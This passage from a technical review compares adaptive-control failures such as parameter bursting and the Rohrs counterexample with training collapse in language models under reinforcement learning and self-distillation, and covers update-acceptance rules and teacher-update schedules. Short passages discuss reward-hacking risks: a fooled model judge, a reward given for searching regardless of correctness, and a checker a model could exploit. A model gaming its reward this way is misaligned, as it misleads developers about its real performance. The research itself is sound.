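An example with a single parameter shows why. Let $\theta^* = 1$, $M = [0, 3]$, $W = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$. In the quiet phase, $w$ varies but stays below 0.005 in size, and the disturbance equals $2w$. The output is then $w + 2w = 3w$, so any algorithm that learns correctly from clean data will estimate the parameter as 3. When $w$ jumps to 5, the algorithm predicts 15 and the plant produces about 5. The same sequence can repeat forever. If the disturbance is a hundred times smaller, the signals in the quiet phase have to be smaller too, but the error is still about 10.

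The theorem covers a wide class of algorithms because its assumptions are mostly properties an engineer would want. The estimates must converge to the true values when the data are clean and persistently exciting, move at finite speed, and stay in $M$. But the theorem is a worst-case result, and random sensor noise would rarely follow the regressor as closely as $v$ does here, although Tsakalis shows that plant behaviour missing from the model can have the same effect.

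If the true parameter changes over time, bursting can occur without a disturbance. The plant can change while the signals are close to zero, and the estimator cannot detect the change until the signals grow again.

Tsakalis also simulated the problem, alternating 85 time units of weak reference signal and disturbance with 15 units of strong signal and no disturbance. A controller that kept its parameters within a fixed set produced bursts at the start of each strong period, and the bursts did not die out. A dead zone made them much smaller but left tracking errors of up to nearly 2 in the strong periods. The best method used a known bound on the disturbance to shrink the permitted set to the parameter values consistent with past data. Its bursts became small after the first cycle, and its tracking error went to zero in the strong periods. If the disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, no parameter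 value may fit the data, and the method then has to start over.

When the simulation began with a strong period instead, no large burst occurred. The final permitted set was much larger because the controller had no data from a burst.

For a language model, $M$ resembles the range of policies that an anchor allows. By analogy, a tighter anchor would limit how bad a sudden failure could be, but would not indicate whether one was coming.

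### Freezing the controller or probing the plant

Bursting needs both continued learning and uninformative data, so an engineer can try to remove either one. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, stop the learning. Their controller damps vibrations in a flexible structure, and it updates its parameters only while a running average of the vibration $z$ is above a threshold:

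$$z_{\mathrm{rms},k} = \sqrt{\gamma\, z_{\mathrm{rms},k-1}^2 + (1-\gamma)\, z_{k-1}^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how many recent readings count. A dead zone would use only the latest reading, which works badly for vibration because even a violent oscillation passes through zero twice per cycle.

Paredes Salazar and Goel tested the stopping rule on an aluminium beam half a metre long, clamped at one end. One shaker disturbed the beam at 20 cycles per second, a second shaker applied the correction, and a laser measured the movement of the tip. The average covered about ten readings, or 0.05 seconds, which is one full cycle of the disturbance. Without the rule, the controller first suppressed the vibration, then kept adjusting its parameters until performance got worse. With the rule, it kept the performance it had reached. They have not yet proved that the parameters stay bounded, and the evidence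 is one beam and a simulation that they designed to make drift likely.

In Anderson's example, the output error is zero at both $\hat b = 1$ and $\hat b = -0.1$, so the current parameters may be unsafe to freeze even when the error is small. The stopping rule helps if it freezes them soon after the error first becomes small, before they have had time to drift.

The alternative is to keep the data informative. If the target in Anderson's example changed from time to time, the two pairs of estimates would predict different responses, and the data would fit the right pair better. To limit how much probing disturbs a working system, some existing methods set the strength of the probing signal from recent tracking and prediction errors, but those errors stay near zero while the estimates drift along the line. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) instead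 ties the signal to the estimator's own measure of uncertainty. The probing fades to zero more slowly than the uncertainty does, and the estimates still converge to the true parameters.

### Code models that improve and then collapse

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems. An external checker ran each program the model wrote and returned a reward of 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes rewarded attempts more probable but, unlike GRPO, does not compare them with other attempts at the same problem. In a single run of 200 steps, the share of programs that passed rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps and then fell to near zero by the end.

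A checker graded the outputs instead of the model, so a loop can collapse without a faulty grader. The checker could still have had gaps, but a model exploiting them would have kept earning a high reward, and here the reward fell. When rewards come from voting, they usually keep rising as accuracy collapses, so a developer can compare the reward and accuracy curves for a first clue about the cause. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the model's solutions around brittle patterns.

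In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model judged the answers, and late in training accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Stopping early avoided the drop but left the judge as easy to fool as before. Giving the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the drop.

External checks probably still reduce the risk. In *Beyond Binary* (2026), a code model trained on scores from a fixed reward model collapsed after about 190 steps, while two methods that based rewards on running the code stayed stable. Lin's run shows that this stability is not guaranteed.

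Lin also trained models in chains of ten 20-step stages, each continuing from the one before. One version used early stopping, which carried the best checkpoint forward and ended the next stage three steps after the point where the previous one had peaked. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Runs | Programs that passed at the end | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
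| REINFORCE | 5 | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 3 | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% |
| GRPO | 5 | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% |
| GRPO with early stopping | 3 | 17.0% | 0–28.1% |

Early stopping and GRPO each seem to help, but none of the four averages exceeds the model's score of about 25% before training. In two of the three runs, combining them gave about three points more than GRPO alone. In the other run, the model passed about a third of the problems after nine stages, then fell to zero in the tenth. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO ended at 6.8% and REINFORCE at 4.9%.

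GRPO did not remove the falls within stages. Under both algorithms, the last reading of a stage was on average about 17 points below the best. This is a weak measure of collapse, though, because the best of 20 noisy readings is usually well above the last even if the model is not changing. Random variation with a standard deviation of 9 points would produce the whole gap.

Another comparison suggests that some of these collapses were less severe than they look. After five stages of REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter models passed 12% of one held-out set of Python problems and 42% of another. An off-the-shelf 32-billion-parameter model scored 38% and 34% on the same two sets, so difficulty does not explain the smaller models' gap. The 200-step run is more convincing evidence of collapse, but it is only one run.

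Lin tested KL penalties in chains of three 50-step stages. Without a penalty, the stages ended at 6%, 75% and 22%. With a penalty, every stage ended at 10% or less. Lin concludes that the penalty makes things worse by tying the model to the degraded state left by the previous stage. But the later stages started at 56% to 75%, which is hard to reconcile with a degraded starting point.

The penalty was also weak. Even with the strongest fixed coefficient, 0.05, an exact update could multiply the odds of a rewarded answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, by the formula from the voting example. Lin describes the constraint as similar to elastic weight consolidation, a method that holds important weights near their old values, but the experiment penalised changes in the model's outputs. The experiment therefore shows that a loose KL penalty does not prevent this kind of collapse, but it leaves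 open how well a tight KL penalty or a penalty on changes to important weights would work.

### Little warning, and not always the same outcome

When the performance of Lin's models fell, about 78% of the drop from peak to end typically happened in a single step. Noise also inflates this figure, but a monitor that averages over many steps would react late to such a sudden drop.

Collapse can also be hard to reproduce. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run in which a small Gemma 4 model's training accuracy fell to zero within 60 steps while the size of the updates spiked. A second run with the same random seeds did not collapse. A successful rerun therefore does not show that the problem is gone.

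The cause of a collapse is also easy to misread. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose training score kept rising from step 1302 while its accuracy on separate questions fell. Its outputs had become very long, so the developers doubled the length limit, but the collapse came back at step 1416. They eventually blamed the reward, which gave points for searching and good formatting whether or not the answer was right.

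The model's written reasoning may show early signs of collapse. *ProofVerifier* (2026), which trains models to check mathematical proofs, reports that the reasoning often became visibly odd just before accuracy dropped, while the final verdict could still be correct. If this holds more widely, reading samples of the reasoning would give an earlier warning than the reward does.

### How far collapse resembles bursting

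A controller that bursts and a language model that collapses both fail suddenly after a period of good scores. The burst produces large, varied signals that reveal the estimator's errors, but a collapsed model produces wrong answers, which give very little information about the right ones when the checker only marks pass or fail.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 25% chance of passing, all 16 fail about 1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, all 16 fail about 85% of the time. Problems with no passing attempt give no training signal, so collapse in this case removes excitation, whereas a burst would supply it. Self-graded loops are even worse off because they can keep rewarding the collapsed answer.

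A collapsed language model therefore may not recover. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) show in a simplified model of voting rewards that reversing a collapse can take more exploration than preventing one.

Direct evidence on recovery is limited. Lin restarted training from several checkpoints of the 200-step run. After 20 more steps, the model from step 50 passed 81% of problems and the model from step 150 passed none. Lin concludes that the collapsed model could not recover within 20 steps. But the step-150 model passed 41% at the start of its new run. Averaged over all 20 steps, the step-50 model passed 27% and the step-150 model passed 24%, so most of the difference between them comes from the final measurement.

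To show true bursting in a language model, researchers would need to observe the whole cycle. Before the collapse, the weights would have to move mostly in directions that hardly affect the model's answers to its training prompts, while accuracy on those prompts stayed high. The collapse would have to generate data that constrain those same directions, and further training on these data, without a rollback or new labels, would have to restore accuracy. Researchers could also check whether cleaner grades delay the collapse. They should delay a true burst in a similar way to España and Praly's example, where halving the disturbance makes the quiet stage four times as long.

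An intervention would be more convincing than any of these observations. Researchers could compare two runs, one with added prompts that constrain the drifting directions and one with the same number of added ordinary prompts. If the constraining prompts prevented the collapse and the ordinary ones did not, lack of excitation would be the likely cause.

Lin's chained runs rise and fall repeatedly, somewhat like a series of bursts, but each stage was a fresh start. The changes made between stages could explain the recoveries even if the collapse produced no informative data.

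### Testing an update before keeping it

Most of a collapse can happen in one step, so a rule meant to predict it may act too late. A developer can instead apply the update to a copy of the model, test the copy, and keep it only if it passes. TAME, the framework Hamm and Zhang propose for rewritten prompts and answers, works this way. It is named for its four parts: tolerance, anchor, margin and evaluation data.

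Let $\hat u$ be a version's estimated average score and $\hat s_c$ its estimated score on task category $c$. The rule replaces the current version $h$ with a candidate $h'$ only if

$$\hat u(h') - \hat u(h) \ge \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat s_c(h') \ge a_c - \eta \;\text{ for every } c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the margin, $\eta$ is the tolerance, and the anchor $a_c$ is a score for the candidate to match, not a policy that pulls the model back.

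The margin protects the average, provided that $\tau$ exceeds the error in the estimated gain, and it also stops the loop from cycling between versions. However, a margin large enough to guarantee this can block almost every change. With six categories and 100 test items in each, the required margin was 0.19, and the loop accepted only one change across 18,000 simulated runs. Smaller margins can still work in practice. Hamm and Zhang had a 4-billion-parameter model edit a prompt that was already good. Without a margin, the average score fell by more than two points at some stage in seven of ten runs. A margin of one standard error prevented this in all ten runs and kept almost all of the gain.

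The anchor protects the individual categories, and its choice matters more than it might seem. Comparing each candidate with the current version lets small losses add up. Suppose that $\eta = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.01$, and that each update raises a model's arithmetic score by 0.07 and lowers its formatting score by 0.05. Every update passes. After ten of them, arithmetic has gone from 0.2 to 0.9 and formatting from 0.8 to 0.3. If the anchor is the starting score, the rule rejects the second update. Hamm and Zhang prove that with this anchor no category ever falls by more than

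$$\eta + 2\bar\varepsilon$$

below where it started, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the largest estimation error, however many updates the rule accepts. Using the best score so far as the anchor gives the same protection relative to that best score, but rejects more candidates.

In 13 of their 30 prompt-editing runs without an anchor, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level. In one case, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. None of these losses was still visible in the final prompt, so a test at the end would have missed them. With the starting score or the best score as the anchor, no such loss occurred in 30 runs. However, the average rose less under these two rules, by 37 and 34 points, compared with 44 points under the most permissive rule.

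One experiment shows why the proposer, the process that suggests updates, must not see the test data. When the rule used only ten items per category and the editing model could see them, the measured gain was 6.8 points higher than the true gain. Hiding the items cut the excess to 4.6 points. Some excess remained because choosing the best of many candidates on a small test favours those that scored well by chance. Lin's early stopping has the same weakness when it picks the peak of a noisy curve.

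Using fresh items for every decision takes a lot of data, so Hamm and Zhang also show how to reuse a test set. The proposer may learn only whether the rule accepted each candidate, and the developer has to replace the set after a fixed number of acceptances. With six categories, 300 decisions and at most ten acceptances, 10,000 items per category are enough to keep every estimate within about 0.06 of the true value with 95% probability.

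The theorems require a fixed evaluator, independent test items and scores for everything that matters. They do not cover behaviour that no category measures, such as the readability of a model's reasoning. If the evaluator is a judge with a known maximum bias, the bound on each category is looser, and if it is a language model whose bias is unknown, the bound no longer holds. A self-grading loop can therefore propose updates but cannot use these theorems to certify them.

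Hamm and Zhang tested only prompts, but their proofs require only that a version have fixed scores, so they should also apply to saved model weights. A sudden collapse would then be the easiest failure to catch. Testing on fifty fresh problems gives a pass rate with a standard error of at most 7 points, which is enough to detect a fall from 81% to near zero. Detecting a loss of one point per update takes thousands of problems, or an anchor that stays fixed while the losses accumulate.

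## Adaptation speed and self-distillation

Testing every update takes a lot of data, so developers may prefer to make a training loop safer by slowing it down. Control engineers found that adapting too fast can make a stable system unstable, and later that slow adaptation helps only if it moves in the right direction. Both findings matter for self-distillation, where a language model learns from a teacher derived from itself and the developer must choose how quickly the teacher changes.

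### The MIT rule

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the MIT rule in the late 1950s as a simple way for a controller to adjust itself. It is gradient descent on the squared error. Let $e$ be the gap between the plant's output and the output of a reference model, and let $\theta$ be a setting of the controller. The rule is

$$\theta' = -g\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta},$$

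where $g$ is the adaptation gain. Each adjustment makes the error smaller, provided that the error responds to $\theta$ at once.

Real plants take time to respond. Suppose that the engineer knows everything about a plant except its gain $k_p$, and that the plant's output $y$ follows

$$y'' + a y' + b y = k_p\, \theta R,$$

where $R$ is a constant command. Engineers write such a plant as $1/(s^2 + as + b)$, multiplied by its gain. With $a$ and $b$ positive it is stable, so the output settles for any fixed $\theta$. The reference model responds in the same way and settles at $y_m = k_m R$, where $k_m$ is the model's gain. Since the effect of $\theta$ on the output is proportional to $y_m$, the rule becomes

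$$\theta' = -g\,(y - y_m)\,y_m.$$

Differentiating the plant equation and substituting this rule gives

$$e''' + a e'' + b e' + g k_p k_m R^2\, e = 0.$$

A standard test, the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, shows that the error dies out only if

$$g\, k_p k_m R^2 < ab.$$

Above this limit, the oscillations in the error grow. Let $a$, $b$, $k_p$ and $k_m$ all be 1, and let $g = 0.5$. With a command of 1, the left side is 0.5 and each oscillation is about 28% as large as the last. With the same plant and learning rule but a command of 2, the left side is 2 and each oscillation is about 2.5 times as large as the last.

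The cause is that the rule keeps raising $\theta$ while the output is still catching up, so $\theta$ is already too high by the time the error reaches zero. The gradient formula omits this delay because it holds $\theta$ constant.

The limit depends on $R^2$, so doubling the command quadruples the effective speed of learning. Testing the controller with small commands can therefore give misleading results. Normalising each update by the size of the signals removes this dependence, much as doubling every reward leaves GRPO's scores unchanged.

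### Slow learning and averaging

*Time-scale separation* means keeping the learning slow compared with the process that it learns from. The plant then has time to settle after each small change in $\theta$, and the engineer can replace its fluctuating signals with their averages. If the learning rule is $\theta' = g f(\theta, x)$, where $x$ stands for the plant's signals, the averaged rule is

$$\bar\theta' = g \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T f\big(\bar\theta,\, x_{\bar\theta}(t)\big)\,dt,$$

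where $x_{\bar\theta}(t)$ is how the plant would behave if $\theta$ stayed at $\bar\theta$. A standard theorem guarantees that for small enough $g$, the true $\theta$ stays close to $\bar\theta$ for a time of order $1/g$. If the averaged rule converges exponentially to some value and $\theta$ starts near it, $\theta$ stays close indefinitely.

For the plant above, the averaged rule is

$$\bar\theta' = -\frac{g k_p k_m R^2}{b}\,(\bar\theta - \theta^*),$$

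where $\theta^*$ is the correct setting. This equation is stable for every $g$, so it misses the instability completely. The true system becomes unstable once the averaged learning rate, $g k_p k_m R^2/b$, reaches $a$. If the plant oscillates, its own oscillations die out at the rate $a/2$, so learning has to be less than twice as fast as the plant settles. Engineers usually aim for much slower learning than that.

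Even slow learning can move $\theta$ in the wrong direction. Suppose the command is a sine wave and the real plant lags behind the reference model by an angle $\varphi$. Averaging multiplies the correcting term by $\cos\varphi$, which is negative when the lag exceeds 90 degrees. The rule then makes $\theta$ diverge, and reducing $g$ only delays the failure.

### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues used an unmodelled lag of this kind to challenge the whole field. They took several published adaptive controllers that assumed the plant was $2/(s+1)$, and applied them to

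$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}.$$

The second factor limits which feedback gains are safe, even though it responds about fifteen times faster than the first and a designer could reasonably leave it out. The assumed plant is stable at every positive gain, but the real one starts to oscillate at 16.1 radians per second once the gain passes about 17. In the simulations, the gain drifted past this limit when the command oscillated at that frequency, and also when a constant command was combined with a small oscillating disturbance. Every real plant has some unmodelled dynamics and disturbance, so Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published algorithms were likely to fail in practice.

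Karl Åström analyzed the examples in a 1983 reply. At 16.1 radians per second the real plant lags by 180 degrees, while a plant like the assumed one never lags by more than 90, so data at this frequency cannot lead the controller to a good model. In the other example, the constant command constrains only one combination of the controller's two settings, so the disturbance can change the other combination. Commands that vary slowly, at frequencies where the simple model is accurate, avoid both problems. Bradley Riedle and Petar Kokotovic later used averaging to find the stability boundary. Roughly, slow adaptation is stable if most of the signal's power is at frequencies where the lag is small.

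The counterexample shows that unmodelled dynamics can destabilise adaptation, even when adaptation is slow, though leakage, projection and better-chosen signals can each prevent the failure. Extending this result to language models is an inference. A training step treats the grader or teacher as fixed, so if the update also changes the teacher, the learning rule does not model that change.

### Forms of self-distillation

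In the oldest form of self-distillation, a developer trains a model on a fixed dataset, replaces the labels with the model's predictions, and trains a fresh copy on the relabelled data. In 2020 Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett proved, for a broad class of regression problems, that repeating this strengthens *regularisation*, the part of training that favours simple functions over a close fit to the data.

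The mechanism is easiest to see with a constant penalty $c$. One round of training multiplies each pattern in the labels by

$$\frac{d}{d+c},$$

where $d$ measures how easily the model can represent that pattern. Suppose that the factor is 0.95 for a real trend and 0.5 for noise. After three rounds, 86% of the trend and 12.5% of the noise remain, so the fit has probably improved. After thirty rounds, the noise is gone but so is 79% of the trend. The model then underfits, because every round shrinks the trend and none brings in new data.

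A second form uses an older copy of the student, or a moving average of its past weights, as the teacher. A third gives the teacher extra information. In *on-policy self-distillation*, which is an example of the third form, the teacher scores the student's own attempt token by token, as in the derivative example. This teacher often also uses older or averaged weights, as in the second form.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used expert demonstrations as the extra information. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time without a demonstration and 100% of the time with one. They also show that one version of the method is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the token reward

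$$r_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the demonstration and $y_{<t}$ the attempt so far. The model therefore grades its own tokens, and the external evidence enters through $c$. Since this evidence is available in every round, the loop does not have to shrink towards underfitting.

Averaging suggests what a slow teacher does. If the student has time to settle before the teacher $\phi$ changes much, the teacher follows

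$$\phi' = \alpha\,\big(S(\phi) - \phi\big),$$

where $S(\phi)$ is where the student would settle under that teacher. The update rate $\alpha$ sets the speed, but the direction comes from the extra information.

For example, suppose this information always multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4 and halves the odds that the model stops to check its work. Both probabilities start at 20%. A student that fully matches a frozen teacher ends at 50% right answers and 11% checking. If the developer then copies the student into the teacher and repeats the training twice more, the student ends at 94% and 3%. A frozen teacher, like any fixed anchor, limits both the benefit and the side effect, whereas updating the teacher compounds them. Real effects would vary from round to round, but the example shows why slower updates can delay a harmful change without preventing it.

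### When to update the teacher

The most detailed comparison of schedules dates from June 2026. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others. The teacher's prompt included a correct attempt by the student at the same question if there was one, and otherwise any available feedback. (Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the field, describe the study as giving the teacher no extra information, but its appendix says that it did.)

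Some teachers copied the student every $M$ steps and stayed frozen in between. Others were moving averages, updated at every step by

$$\phi_t = (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the student's weights. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the average age of the teacher's weights is about the same as with a copy every 50 steps. The starting weights make up 13% of this teacher after 50 steps and practically none of it after 300. The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

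| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps | Best point in the 300-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied every step | Stopped at step 16 | – | – |
| Copied every 2 steps | 22.5% | – | – |
| Copied every 3 steps | 67.3% | – | – |
| Copied every 20 steps | 62.9% | – | – |
| Copied every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.04$ | 71.3% | 71.3% | 79.8% |
| Never updated | 69.7% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
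| Updated only on evidence of progress | – | 80.6% | 80.9% |

Copying at every step failed almost immediately. Responses had passed 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the researchers stopped the run without measuring accuracy. When copying happened every two steps, the average response length jumped from about 2,600 to 6,700 tokens in a single step, at step 88.

Guo and colleagues conclude that periods when the teacher is completely frozen keep training stable, and that the teacher's average age matters less. The evidence is mixed. Copying every 50 steps beat the moving average with the same average age by four points after 100 steps. However, the moving average beat copying every 20 steps by eight points, and copying every 3 steps also beat copying every 20. These were single runs, and the best one, which copied every 50 steps, had only one refresh that could have affected it before the test at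 step 100.

The longer runs reversed the order. When the student was copied to the teacher every 50 steps, accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189. All three chemistry runs and all three biology runs on this schedule collapsed, while accuracy never fell to zero in the same number of runs with the moving average. Guo and colleagues blame the refresh at step 150, which made an unstable student the new target. The student's entropy at that step was nearly twice its average for the run. A control supports this explanation. Freezing the same run's teacher from step 100 onwards prevented the collapse and gave a final accuracy of 76.5%.

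Their own method refreshes the teacher only if at least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh, the average reward over the latest five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at that refresh, and the longest response is no more than 3.2 times the average length. In the chemistry run it refreshed the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward never rose enough for a fourth refresh, but accuracy improved by another five points while the teacher stayed frozen.

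The reward condition probably matters most. When Guo and colleagues removed it, the run collapsed at step 218. Removing the minimum wait lowered final accuracy to 73.1%, and removing the length condition lowered it to 77.1%. Unlike a fixed schedule or a moving average, the reward condition also limits how many times the teacher can change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so requiring a gain of more than 0.05 each time allows fewer than twenty refreshes, however long training lasts.

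This protection depends on external evidence, because only answers that matched the answer key received a reward of 1. In a voting loop, reward can keep rising as accuracy collapses, so the same rule could approve a refresh while the model is getting worse. The rule's reliability depends on its test, as it does for the acceptance rules for individual updates.

The method also scored higher than the moving average on three other tasks, by 1.4 points in biology, 4.3 in physics and 5.5 in tool use. The biology test had 50 questions, so its 1.4-point difference is less than one question.

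### Conflicting verdicts on moving averages

In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion. Training with a frozen teacher was stable but gave weaker results. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, because small random changes in the probabilities fed back on themselves. Using a moving average of the student as the teacher was stable and gave the best results.

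Two other studies are less directly relevant. *Learning from the Self-future* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked response and fills in the tokens in any order. The teacher is given part of the student's finished response. *E²-OPSD* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares one published method that uses a moving average with another that freezes the teacher.

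| Study | Frozen teacher | Moving teacher | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Stable but weaker | Stable and stronger | Moving average |
| Guo and colleagues, end of the run | 72.5% | 71.3% | Frozen, narrowly |
| Guo and colleagues, best point | 73.8% | 79.8% | Moving average |
| Luo and colleagues, school mathematics | 81.0% | 79.7% | Frozen |
| Liu and colleagues, four models | Ahead on two | Ahead on two | Neither |

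Much of the conflict between the first two studies may come from when they measured accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions, which is closer to a run's peak than to its end. In the chemistry experiment, the moving average also reached a higher peak than the frozen teacher, but then lost about eight points. If this pattern holds more widely, a moving average is the better choice for developers who have labelled questions for choosing when to stop, and a frozen teacher is safer for those who don't. The gap between the peaks is probably somewhat inflated, because taking the best of 300 test results favours whichever curve fluctuates more.

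The other two studies are largely inconclusive. Luo, Chen and colleagues do not explain how their moving teacher changed, so it may have been a live copy of the student. The methods that Liu and colleagues compared also differ in the information they give the teacher and in how they measure divergence. In the short runs with voting rewards, a slowly updated teacher also did better than a frozen one.

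The studies agree that using an exact copy of the student as the teacher at every step is dangerous. But freezing the teacher does not guarantee stability. Luo, Chen and colleagues froze it by default, and some of their runs still collapsed after peaking.

### Problems that a slower teacher does not solve

Some failures occur because the teacher is given the answer. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the student would write "wait" with a probability of 0.2, and the teacher with a probability of only 0.05, because it does not need to reconsider. The token reward is then $\ln(0.05/0.2)$, or about −1.4, so training makes the student less likely to write "wait", even if reconsidering would have led it to the right answer.

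Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, measured this effect with a frozen teacher. They counted ten words that express doubt or checking, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". After self-distillation, Qwen3-1.7B's use of these words fell from about 10 to about 8 per 1,000 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1% to 33.9%. Each of the three models in the study lost about two points on average across four mathematics tests.

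The teacher was biased against words of doubt before the first update. In 800 attempts by the untrained model, Peng and colleagues found 9,807 places where the student's most likely next token was a word of doubt and the teacher's was not. Two thirds of these were among the 10% of tokens where the student was most uncertain. Because the teacher and student had identical weights at this point, no schedule for updating the weights can remove the bias.

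It is less clear that the lost words caused the lower accuracy. When Peng and colleagues excluded the most uncertain half of the tokens from training, words expressing doubt returned to their original frequency, but accuracy stayed at 33.9%. They suggest that the student then also missed useful corrections at those tokens. At uncertain tokens where the teacher would discourage the student's choice, their own method mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of the original model, which has not seen the solution. This method raised accuracy to 40.6%, although words expressing doubt recovered only to 8.6 per 1,000 tokens.

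Liu and colleagues describe what looks like the opposite failure. With a frozen teacher, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's and stayed there, which they call *entropy overshoot*. They attribute it partly to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual loss, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})$, penalises a student heavily for assigning almost no probability to a token that is plausible under the teacher, but only lightly for spreading its probability too widely.

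Missing information could have the same effect. Suppose two problems look alike to the student at some step, but the teacher has the solutions, which show that one calls for token A and the other for token B. The teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 each time. The student cannot distinguish the problems, so it matches the teacher best by giving each token a probability of 0.5. Its entropy is then 0.69, compared with 0.33 for the teacher, and further training does not close the gap.

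To counter both causes, Liu and colleagues gave the teacher a similar solved problem instead of the solution to the current one. They also reversed the direction of the divergence at tokens where the student was more uncertain than the teacher. For Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 44.5% before training, 44.6% after ordinary self-distillation and 48.9% with their full method. Ordinary self-distillation overshot in this experiment and accuracy barely changed, whereas Peng and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy on the same model with different training data.

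Suppressed doubt and excess entropy can occur together, because a model can be uncertain about each token and still solve a problem in only a few ways. Robert and Qader cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which self-distillation raised the success rate from 71.9% to 73.4% with one attempt but lowered it from 83.6% to 78.5% with 16 attempts. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO but produced less varied solutions.

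Robert and Qader propose a general rule, drawn partly from robotics, that a teacher's extra information helps only if the student could work it out from what it sees after training. For example, a driving program that sees a street's exact layout can teach one that has only a camera, because the camera image also shows the layout. The rule fits much of the evidence on mathematics, where hints and corrections of specific errors have tended to work better than full solutions.

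But the rule seems too strict for facts. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The student could not have worked out these facts from the questions, but its strict accuracy rose from 0% to 89%. It could store the facts in its weights, and they were still true at test time, whereas the answer to one mathematics problem is of little use on the next.

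The student can also copy references to material that is not in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their models sometimes began an answer with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when the prompt contained no such text. They suppressed these phrases by leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss, but they regard this as a makeshift solution.

Even a fixed teacher with no special information can cause a collapse. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary distillation, with a separate 4-billion-parameter model teaching a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The training loss converged normally, but 99.4% of the student's final responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote such text itself, but it gave relatively high scores to the student's long, repetitive attempts, and training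 made those more common. Excluding responses that hit the length limit from training reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by about three points. A teacher that writes well may still score a student's text badly, and updating the teacher more slowly does not fix this.

### Evidence on forgetting

Training on a new task can also damage older skills, and there is a fairly strong case that self-distillation does less of this damage than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on six general benchmarks before and after it learned a new task. Its average score before training was 65.5%.

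| New task | New-task accuracy, fine-tuning | New-task accuracy, self-distillation | Older skills, fine-tuning | Older skills, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Chemistry training with self-distillation lowered the instruction-following score from 74.3% to 66.8%, a drop not visible in the averages. Chemistry training with fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, self-distillation largely preserved performance on the earlier tasks, while fine-tuning did not.

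One reason may be that the student trains on its own text, which keeps it closer to its starting policy. Robert and Qader discuss an earlier study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that KL divergence from the starting policy, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. On the tool-use task, the teacher with a demonstration was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model.

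Results conflict on whether self-distillation causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Robert and Qader cite *Denser ≠ Better*, in which self-distillation caused more forgetting than GRPO over a sequence of tasks and sometimes collapsed. They also cite a study by Jonas Hübotter and colleagues in which it caused less forgetting than GRPO after a single task. Robert and Qader suggest that forgetting under self-distillation falls between that of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because a target for every token constrains the model more than one reward per answer, but they acknowledge that the second study contradicts this order. Damage that builds up over many tasks could explain the conflicting results, but so could other differences between the experiments.

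The choice of teacher may matter more over a long sequence of tasks. A moving average with $\alpha = 0.02$ retains 13% of the original weights after 100 steps and 0.2% after 300, so it eventually loses the same skills as the student and cannot restore them. A frozen teacher would keep those skills but would have no training on the tasks learned since. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task being trained, so their ranking of schedules may not hold for older skills.
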